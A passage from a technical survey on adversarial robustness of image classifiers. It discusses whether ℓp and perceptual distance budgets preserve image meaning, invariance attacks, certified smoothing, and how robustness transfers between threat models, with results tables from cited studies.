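Generators and decoders can also add faint texture that nobody notices. An attack that adjusts thousands of numbers could lengthen a bird's beak and also add a weak pattern across its feathers, and the pattern alone could change the label. One version of the attack by Song and colleagues makes this more likely because it adds a small adjustable change to every pixel of the generated image. Their results against the certified classifiers came from the version without this change.

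Čermák and Adam looked for hidden patterns in the least significant bit of each pixel, which shows whether its brightness, usually stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, is odd or even. In the blank background of a handwritten digit, these bits form a regular pattern that a change of one brightness level would break. The pixel attack on the standard classifier disturbed this pattern throughout. The decoder attacks left it intact, which rules out faint noise in the background. The test is of little use for the strokes, where brightness varies anyway. The pixel attack on the robust classifier also preserved the pattern, so passing the test does not show that an attack works through visible features.

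Blurring tests the cause of the errors more directly, because it removes fine patterns and leaves larger changes in place. When Xiao and colleagues averaged each pixel with its eight neighbours, the CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled 45% to 50% of the flow-field images correctly. In those cases, the original error depended on fine detail, not on a visible bend in the object. The cause of the remaining errors is unclear, because blurring also causes errors.

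Testing the image on other classifiers would reveal patterns that work only on one network, but not the faint class patterns that many networks respond to. The most convincing check would be to make the described change by itself, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark. If someone lengthened the beak in an image editor and the classifier still labelled the image "bird", the longer beak was not why the attack changed the label.

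### Certificates for changes that occur in the data

Earlier certificates for describable changes covered a family fixed in advance, such as a set of deformations. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, take the permitted changes from the data instead. For each image they find the 500 most similar training images and compute the directions in which those vary, and by how much. They then apply randomised smoothing with noise that is strong in the directions of large variation and weak in the others. The certificate covers the ellipsoid

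$$z = x + U \Lambda^{1/2} v, \quad \|v\|_2 \le \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where the columns of *U* are the directions, Λ contains the variances along them, σ scales the noise, *p* is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the same answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the radius is 1.5 and the similar images have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the ellipsoid extends 4.5 in the first and 0.15 in the second.

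On a task of detecting smiles in photographs of faces, with σ = 1, this method certified the correct answer for 86% of 100 test images. Ordinary smoothing managed 45%, which is what a classifier would get by always answering "no smile". The comparison is uneven, because the ordinary noise was more than six times as long. Niazi and colleagues therefore repeated it with noise of equal length:

| Noise, all of the same length | Certified and correct |
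|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 47% |
| Equal in the directions found from similar images | 82% |
| Scaled to the variation in each of those directions | 86% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from restricting the directions in which the attacker may change an image, since a threat model that rules out most changes is easier to withstand. The images have 150,528 coordinates and the ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions, so it does not cover faint pixel noise outside those directions.

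The guarantee also applies only if the noise stays fixed at the setting computed for *x*. If an attacker submits a different image *z* from the ellipsoid, the system will look up the training images most similar to *z* and may use different noise, and the certificate does not cover the system's answer in that case. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem by using the same noise for every image.

The directions also aren't named for the features they change. In the noisy copies, Niazi and colleagues saw changes in hair, skin tone and eye shape, which a smile detector should ignore. They also saw altered smiles, and mouths that had opened or closed. A detector that gives the same answer for all these copies is stable, but the correct answer may have changed for some of them.

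## Does a small distance guarantee that the meaning is unchanged?

A classifier that gives the same answer for every allowed image is right only if the true label also stays the same, and the altered smiles show that the label may change. The same doubt applies to budgets in ℓp norms, because two images can look alike when they are far apart in norm, or look different when they are close together.

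### Far apart but alike, close but different

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) give evidence of both in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. A slight rotation and shift of a CIFAR-10 photograph changed at least 3,010 of its 3,072 coordinates. The ℓ2 distance between the two pictures was at least 15.8, more than thirty times the common limit of 0.5, yet they look nearly the same.

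To study the opposite case, they recruited 399 people online and had each of them label 25 images, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw attacks meant to fool only a robust network, and a third saw changes of about the same size meant to mislead people as well. For the digits, a team member made these last changes by hand in an image editor. For the photographs, an attack steered towards images with low structural similarity to the original, a measure that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label:

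| Budget | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 5% of an MNIST digit's pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The edited digits are the clearest case of changed meaning. Participants matched the label only 3% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, and reported high confidence, so they saw a different digit. With the photographs, confidence fell along with accuracy, which suggests that many images had become hard to recognize without turning into anything else. The budgets for photographs were also large. An ℓ2 length of 6 is twelve times the common budget, and 0.1 is about three times 8/255.

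Some norms may preserve labels better than others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. A 3 and a 7 differed in 63 of 784 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 had an ℓ2 distance of 3.21. Under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, some digits of different classes were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. Under ℓ∞, the same pairs were almost as far apart as two images can be, because at least one pixel went from black to white.

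This favours ℓ∞, but a large ℓ∞ budget can still allow changes in meaning. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image, so no classifier can resist all changes of that size to images from two different classes. Below 0.5, an attacker can still draw faint strokes that appear in no real digit, and comparing pairs of real digits cannot show how people would interpret those strokes.

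### Changing the label while the classifier keeps its answer

An ordinary attack changes the classifier's answer and is supposed to leave the true label alone. An invariance attack does the reverse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write *O*(*x*) for the label people give an image and ⊥ for "unreadable". Starting from an image *x* that the classifier *f* gets right, the attacker needs an image *x*′ with

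$$f(x') = f(x), \quad O(x') \neq O(x), \quad O(x') \neq \bot, \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Without the budget, the attacker could submit any ordinary digit that the classifier mistakes for the original class.

Such an attack can work against a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The rounding removes changes of less than 0.5 to a fully black or white pixel, which makes the classifier very robust in ℓ∞. But if somebody draws the missing strokes of a 4 onto a 1 in dark grey, the rounding removes those strokes too. People see a 4, but the network receives the same input as for the original 1. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows pairs of images like this.

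The same paper uses a geometric toy problem to show that the two kinds of attack find different errors. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier computes a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer stays the same. On the outer sphere, the attacker can shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the ignored ones, so that the point stays on its sphere but the answer changes. A test that used only ordinary attacks would find no errors on the inner sphere.

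For MNIST, the researchers needed an attack that worked without consulting any classifier, because collecting human labels for each classifier separately would have been expensive. The ℓ0 version goes as follows:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and all the training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate these by up to 20°, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and shear and resize them, assuming that such changes leave their labels intact.
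3. Pick the result that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, say a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
5. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use an image generator to judge which result is most plausible as a 3.

The last two steps remove changes that don't help, such as a slightly longer tail on the 3, and halve the number of altered pixels on average. The ℓ∞ version is simpler. It chooses a nearby digit from a suitable class and moves every pixel towards it by at most the budget.

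Tramèr and colleagues showed the altered digits to 40 people and counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55% of digits, changing 26 pixels on average. The ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, the success rate at 0.4 rose to 88%. The automatic attack's success rate therefore greatly understates how often a change of this size can alter which digit people see.

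They then compared the classifiers' answers with people's new labels on the successful images:

| Classifier | ℓ0 attack | ℓ∞ attack, 0.3 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Built to resist ℓ0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

Every robust classifier matched human labels less often than the standard one did. The sets are small (the percentages at 0.3 are consistent with a set of 21 images), but the differences are large. The standard classifier also did badly at 0.3, so robust training isn't the only reason a classifier misses such changes.

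### When more robustness means more errors

Some of these errors are unavoidable for a robust classifier. Let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that gives *x* a different readable label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \|\delta\| : O(x + \delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \}$$

If a classifier keeps the answer *y* for every change up to a radius larger than ε\*(*x*), the distance to the nearest image that people label differently, it gets that image wrong. A certificate for that radius proves that the classifier makes this error. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier certified to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits edited by hand within that limit. This does not contradict the certificate, which guarantees agreement with the original labels.

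A smaller radius would avoid this error but allow others. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Shifting the 3 sideways by one pixel changes more than 20 pixels but leaves it a 3. A classifier that ignores every 20-pixel change calls the 5 a 3, while one that ignores only smaller changes may still misclassify the shifted 3. The right radius also varies from image to image, since some pairs of digits are easier to turn into one another than others.

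A radius below every ε\*(*x*) would in principle be harmless, but Tramèr and colleagues found that even classifiers trained at ℓ∞ radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than a standard classifier did on the invariance attacks, which allowed much larger changes. Agreement fell further as the training radius grew. The definition of ε\* does not explain this, because the classifiers were trained to ignore only small changes but had evidently learned to ignore some larger ones too.

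Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only centred, upright and nearly black-and-white digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by adapting a toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues. One feature is always 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and people classify by its sign. A second feature is 1 or −1 and is unrelated to the class in general, but it matches the label in, say, 99% of the tidied-up dataset. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99, an attacker can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second is therefore 99% accurate and completely robust to this attacker, even though it ignores the feature that defines the class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be like the second feature, since it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but wouldn't if the digits were drawn with thicker or thinner pens.

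Varying the training data should weaken these accidental patterns. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits. At large radii, these classifiers still did worse than a standard classifier.

### Attacked photographs that people no longer recognise

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is about 10 to 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results are weak evidence about the standard benchmark. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether attacks on that benchmark leave the meaning of an image unchanged. Their best classifier had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, with AutoAttack succeeding on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled all of these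 attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest didn't clearly show anything. The attack followed the gradients of a highly robust network, and perturbations against robust networks sway people most. An attack on a standard network with the same perturbation budget might have made far fewer images invalid.

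This limits what the benchmark can measure. A classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would be marked wrong on all 727, so it would score at most 92.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the average person would score 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label every image on which the network resisted the attack. They also fitted formulas to the results of many training runs to predict how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount and quality of the data, and the fitted curves level off near 90%.

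The two estimates agree strikingly well, but this may be partly a coincidence. The curves describe one family of networks and one way of training them. The human estimate also includes mistakes unrelated to the attack, since the raters misread more than a tenth of the unattacked versions of these tiny photographs. The raters were few and belonged to the research team. Nobody checked whether some other change within the budget would have altered the label of any of the remaining 7,371 images. Any such changes would lower the limit.

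A classifier could score above 92.7% by keeping the original label on images that now look like something else, as the robust MNIST classifiers do, so the limit is not a mathematical one. A score well above it would be a reason for suspicion. Today's best CIFAR-10 classifier scores only 75.28%, and 72% of the errors that Bartoldson and colleagues examined were on images whose label was still recognisable, so most of the gap is still due to the classifiers. Scaling alone is unlikely to close it, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

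A stricter approach is to ask people which changes they can see at all. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, needed budgets for attacks on the bubbles that voters fill in on paper ballots, for which no standard existed. They tried six sizes per attack on images of 2,000 greyscale pixels and printed the results. A panel of six election security experts then chose, by majority vote, levels that they considered imperceptible:

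| Norm | Chosen budget |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 |
| ℓ2 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | 20 |
| ℓ0 | 1 pixel |

These choices show how much an acceptable budget depends on the norm and on the picture. The ℓ∞ budget is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full amount has an ℓ1 norm of about 125, six times the ℓ1 budget. (The tested sizes were far apart, and the next ℓ1 size was 200.) A perturbation also doesn't have to be invisible to preserve the label. A blank bubble with a few visible specks is still blank, so the budgets that preserve the label could be much larger than these.

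### Measuring distance with a network

Researchers could replace norms with a distance that better matches human vision. Structural similarity is an old candidate, but Sharif and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably show whether two images have the same content. On a scale where 1 means identical, two photographs of different animals scored 0.89, while an image of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy scored 0.36.

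Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS instead. Both images pass through an image network. At each position in each layer, the activations are rescaled to a list *â* of length 1, so that only their pattern counts. Dividing each layer by the square root of its width times its height keeps large layers from dominating. The distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the combined lists:

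$$\phi(x) = \left( \frac{\hat{a}_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat{a}_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}} \right), \qquad d(x, x') = \| \phi(x) - \phi(x') \|_2$$

An attacker who wants to raise the loss within this limit can no longer just follow the gradient *g*. Let *J* be the matrix that says how φ responds to small changes in the pixels. The best small step is proportional to

$$(J^\top J)^{-1} g$$

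which gives more weight to changes that φ barely registers. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to two coordinates, but φ responds twice as strongly to the first. The attacker then changes the second four times as much.

This step is expensive to compute, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that another attack works better. It maximises

$$\max_{i \neq y} \left( z_i(x') - z_y(x') \right) - \lambda \max(0, \, d(x, x') - \varepsilon)$$

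where the *z* are the class scores. The first part is the lead of the best wrong class over the true one. The second costs nothing within the limit and grows steadily beyond it, and the attack adjusts λ until the result stays inside. For adversarial training, they use a faster version that skips this adjustment and may overshoot the limit a little.

One study tested whether LPIPS matches what people notice by showing participants two images for a second each and asking whether they were the same. It covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths, for 21 settings in total. LPIPS, computed with an older network, AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. That correlation is between averages for each setting, so LPIPS may be less accurate for single images. The study also didn't test whether people would have labelled the changed images differently.

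Laidlaw and colleagues then tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks that the LPIPS training had not used. The "all four" column counts only images that survived every attack before it, and the last column is the stronger LPIPS attack:

| Training | Ordinary | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Flow field | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
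| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| LPIPS, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Training with LPIPS gave much broader protection than training with a norm. However, it did worse against the norm attacks themselves and, with AlexNet, lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 to 15 points. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best LPIPS-trained classifier withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training. This is probably because LPIPS assigns similar distances to different attacks that people notice equally often, so one limit covers them all. An ℓ2 limit that included every flow field would have to be enormous. The last column is low throughout, so even classifiers trained with LPIPS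 resist few of the changes that this threat model allows.

### Can an attacker fool the distance too?

LPIPS is computed with a neural network, so attackers may be able to fool it as they fool classifiers. The formula for their best step favors changes that barely affect φ. If people notice those changes, the image can look quite different at a small LPIPS distance. This fits appliedAI's finding that Wasserstein attacks in effect fool LPIPS.

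In the human study, two of the seven attacks searched within an LPIPS limit, and LPIPS still predicted what people noticed. This is only a partial answer, because those attacks were designed to fool a classifier. A harder test would be to search for images that look as different as possible at a small LPIPS distance. Another answer is to make the network behind the distance robust. The robust CLIP encoders of Croce and colleagues showed that this need not make the network agree less with human judgments.

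### Counting moves towards other classes

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, avoid networks and make the size of a perturbation depend on where it leads. A norm treats a step towards another class like any other step of the same length. Their projected displacement counts only movement towards images with other labels. For an image *x*, let *x̃* be a training image from another class and **u** the direction from *x* to *x̃*, with length 1. The threat of a perturbation δ is

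$$d_{\text{PD}}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, \mathbf{u} \rangle, 0)}{\frac{1}{2} \| \tilde{x} - x \|_2}$$

with the maximum taken over 50 stored images for each other class. If *x̃* is 10 away, a perturbation of length 5 straight towards it has a threat of 1. At an angle of 60° the threat from *x̃* is 0.5, and at a right angle or pointing away it is 0. The factor of one half is a rule of thumb that stands in for the unknown point at which the label changes. The allowed set is convex, so PGD can project onto it, which is much harder with LPIPS.

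They compared 150 common corruptions of ImageNet photographs, such as noise, blur and fog at five strengths, with the change from one photograph to another of a different class. Many corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the class changes, so no ℓ∞ budget could allow those corruptions and exclude the class changes. Projected displacement separated most of the corruptions from the class changes, about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgements.

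This test suits the method because replacing one photograph with another is the kind of change the definition measures. But the definition can miss small edits that change the meaning. The threat of a perturbation of length 30 is at most 60 divided by the distance to the nearest stored image, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Unless a stored image lies within 60, every such perturbation counts as safe. In the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, however, perturbations of that length usually changed the category that people saw. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19. These edits move an image towards another class, but not towards any particular photograph in the training set.

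Muthukumar and colleagues also re-evaluated six robust ImageNet classifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. When they limited projected displacement as well, robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the best classifier and from 4% to 17% for the weakest. They take this as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe changes. But they set that limit to 16/255 too, far below the threshold of 1 that their theory recommends, so an attacker could move only about 3% of the way to any stored image. Changes that small towards another photograph would rarely alter a label. They also shortened finished attacks to fit the limit instead of searching within it. The same procedure made the ℓ1 attacks of Shirian and colleagues much weaker. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the new threat model would often give lower robust accuracy.

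### Does a correct distance presuppose a correct classifier?

A distance that always respected people's labels would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With it and one labelled example per class, anybody could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest example, so a separate robust classifier would be unnecessary.

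Projected displacement addresses this objection most directly. In its exact form, it divides by the distance at which the true label changes, and Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier then withstands every perturbation with a threat up to 1. Robustness and correctness no longer conflict, but only because the definition already contains the true class boundaries. In practice, they estimate those boundaries from labelled training images, which anyone training a classifier already has. The estimate can rule out some label-changing perturbations without being a perfect classifier, though the small edits show how much it can miss.

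The objection is weaker for evaluation, because an evaluator can use information that the classifier lacks. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the images that people can no longer label. Removing them raised their classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. But an attack on one network made the 727 images invalid. An attack on another network might spoil different images, so people would have to label the results again for each new classifier.

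## What does robustness under one threat model say about another?

Most published robustness figures cover one norm at one budget. Inputs to a deployed classifier may change in other ways. Its robustness to those changes depends on how much they overlap with the tested perturbations and on which features the classifier has learned.

### What geometry guarantees

For any perturbation with *d* coordinates,

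$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d} \, \|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d} \, \|\delta\|_2$$

With CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, √*d* is about 55.4. Common budgets there are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. If a classifier withstands every change within one of these budgets, the inequalities guarantee these radii in the other norms:

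| Withstands every change up to | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 in ℓ2 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 in ℓ1 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations guarantees very little robustness to ℓ2 or ℓ1 perturbations, because those budgets let an attacker concentrate the change on a few coordinates. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, which changes each of their coordinates by about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Conversely, changing every coordinate by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96, far over both budgets. Even random changes within the ℓ∞ budget typically have an ℓ2 norm of about 1.

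These radii are minimums, and a classifier may do much better. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights **w**, and an attacker has to lower the score by *m*. The smallest change that does so has size *m*/‖**w**‖₁ in ℓ∞, *m*/‖**w**‖₂ in ℓ2 and *m*/‖**w**‖∞ in ℓ1. Here are two classifiers whose weights have Euclidean length 1, with *m* = 0.5:

| Weights | Smallest ℓ∞ change | Smallest ℓ2 change | Smallest ℓ1 change |
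|---|---|---|---|
| All on one coordinate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal on all 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 27.7 |

An ℓ2 test doesn't distinguish the two classifiers. The one with concentrated weights easily withstands an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but fails at an ℓ1 budget of 12, and the one with spread-out weights does the reverse. Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours concentrated weights and training against ℓ1 attacks favours spread-out ones, so improving robustness in one norm can reduce it in the other.

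### When no classifier can withstand both

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where one strong feature usually equals the label and many weak features lean slightly towards it. One attacker can make an ℓ∞ change of 2η, enough to reverse the lean of every weak feature, and another can make an ℓ1 change of 2, enough to reverse the strong feature. No classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, can exceed the 50% achieved by always giving the same answer.

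This is because reversing the weak features of inputs from class +1 produces the same distribution as reversing the strong feature of inputs from class −1. In both cases, the strong feature usually equals +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. Any label the classifier gives such an input is therefore wrong for one of the two classes.

Robustness to small rotations and shifts conflicts with ℓ∞ robustness in a similar way, because rotations and shifts can move the strong feature to another position. A classifier can withstand these moves by ignoring every position the feature might reach. It must then rely on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

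Real images may contain features that survive both attacks, so the size of the conflict has to be measured. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one classifier against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and another against ℓ1 changes of about 7.8. The first kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, and the second kept 66.2% under ℓ1 attack. A single classifier that matched both could keep at most 66.2% if the attacker chose the more damaging norm for each image. Against that attacker, the best single classifier they trained, using whichever attack gave the higher loss, kept 61.1%, about five points below that limit. The classifier trained only against ℓ∞ kept 16.4%.

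An attacker can also mix kinds of change, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the ℓ∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on both kinds kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes did less additional damage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms doesn't help the attacker, because the damage from a mixture is a weighted average of the damage from each.

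### Training against a union of norms

On MNIST, a classifier trained against all three norms classified only about half the digits correctly under attack. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This blocks small ℓ∞ changes to a black pixel, but it also makes the gradient there zero, so gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can miss larger changes that would pass the threshold. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, the classifier seemed robust during training, but attacks that don't use gradients could still fool it.

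Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, changed the attack used in training. Instead of running a complete attack in each norm and comparing the results, their method chooses between the norms at every step:

$$\delta_p = \mathrm{proj}_p\left( \delta^{(k)} + v_p \right) \;\text{ for } p = 1, 2, \infty, \qquad \delta^{(k+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(x + \delta_p, y)$$

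Here *v*ₚ is the steepest step under norm *p*, and the projection returns the perturbation to that norm's budget. The attack can therefore take an ℓ∞ step, then an ℓ1 step if that raises the loss more. At the same MNIST budgets, this training raised accuracy against the union to 58.4%. The CIFAR-10 results, for a ResNet-18 and budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, were:

| Trained against | Ordinary | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst of all |
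|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, averaged | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, chosen at each step | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The last classifier's accuracy was less than three points below the specialist's in ℓ∞ and 37 points above it in ℓ1. Its accuracy against the union was one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so it classified nearly every image that it got right under the ℓ∞ attacks correctly under the others too. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

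The ℓ1 row shows that a classifier trained against a single norm can still be vulnerable in that norm. The ℓ1-trained classifier resisted the gradient-based attack used in its training reasonably well, but other ℓ1 attacks reduced its accuracy to 7.9%. This also makes it a poor baseline for judging how much ℓ1 robustness is lost by training against several norms.

### Rankings in different norms

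Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 10 ImageNet classifiers in four norms, using 1,000 images for each. Their attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, which gives robust accuracy at every budget at once. This table shows the CIFAR-10 leader in each of three norms, at 8/255, 0.5 and 12, with two others for comparison:

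| Classifier | Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 67.9% | 70.1% | 9.5% |
| Leader in ℓ2, a ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-18 from the same team | ℓ∞ | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| Leader in ℓ1 | ℓ1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| Union-trained, from Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

The leaders are the best only within this group, since Bunzel's collection includes a more robust ℓ∞ classifier. In the cleanest comparison, between two ResNet-18s, training against ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 13 points but raised ℓ1 robustness by 39. None of the twelve ℓ∞-trained classifiers kept more than 15.4% in ℓ1, while all four ℓ2-trained ones kept at least 27%. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 also beat the union-trained classifier in all three norms, so a good training method can matter more than including every norm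 in training.

Scionis and colleagues compared classifiers without choosing a budget by measuring the area under each one's curve of robust accuracy against budget. They divided this area by that of an imaginary classifier that, on each image, does as well as the group's best classifier for that image. On this measure, a classifier from Gowal and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, ranks first of 20 for ℓ∞ but 13th for ℓ0, 14th for ℓ1 and 16th for ℓ2.

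Its rank falls partly because some of the other classifiers were trained for those norms. Even among the twelve ℓ∞-trained classifiers, though, it drops to tenth in ℓ2. But ranks can exaggerate such differences. Its ℓ2 index is 54.2%, and the highest among the other eleven is only 60.5%.

On ImageNet, three classifiers from one team rank in the top four in all four norms, although they were trained only against ℓ∞. This is weak evidence of broad transfer, because all ten ImageNet classifiers were trained against ℓ∞ and none specialised in another norm. Another pair of classifiers kept 45.3% and 46.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but 4.8% and 25.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 3, and 8.1% and 36.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 40. Classifiers with the same training norm and almost equal ℓ∞ robustness can therefore differ widely in robustness under other norms.

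### Snow, warping and masks

Changes outside the norms test transfer more severely. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark from eight attacks that the classifier must not have seen in training. They include snowflakes, wood-grain rings, warping, pixelation and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. PGD adjusts the settings of each effect, such as the brightness of every snowflake, to cause as many errors as possible. The last column averages accuracy over all eight:

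| ImageNet classifier | Ordinary | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt, trained against ℓ∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

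Adversarial training clearly helped the ResNet-50. But DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabeled images, did best on the unseen attacks despite its low ℓ∞ accuracy. Good ℓ∞ robustness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score on these attacks.

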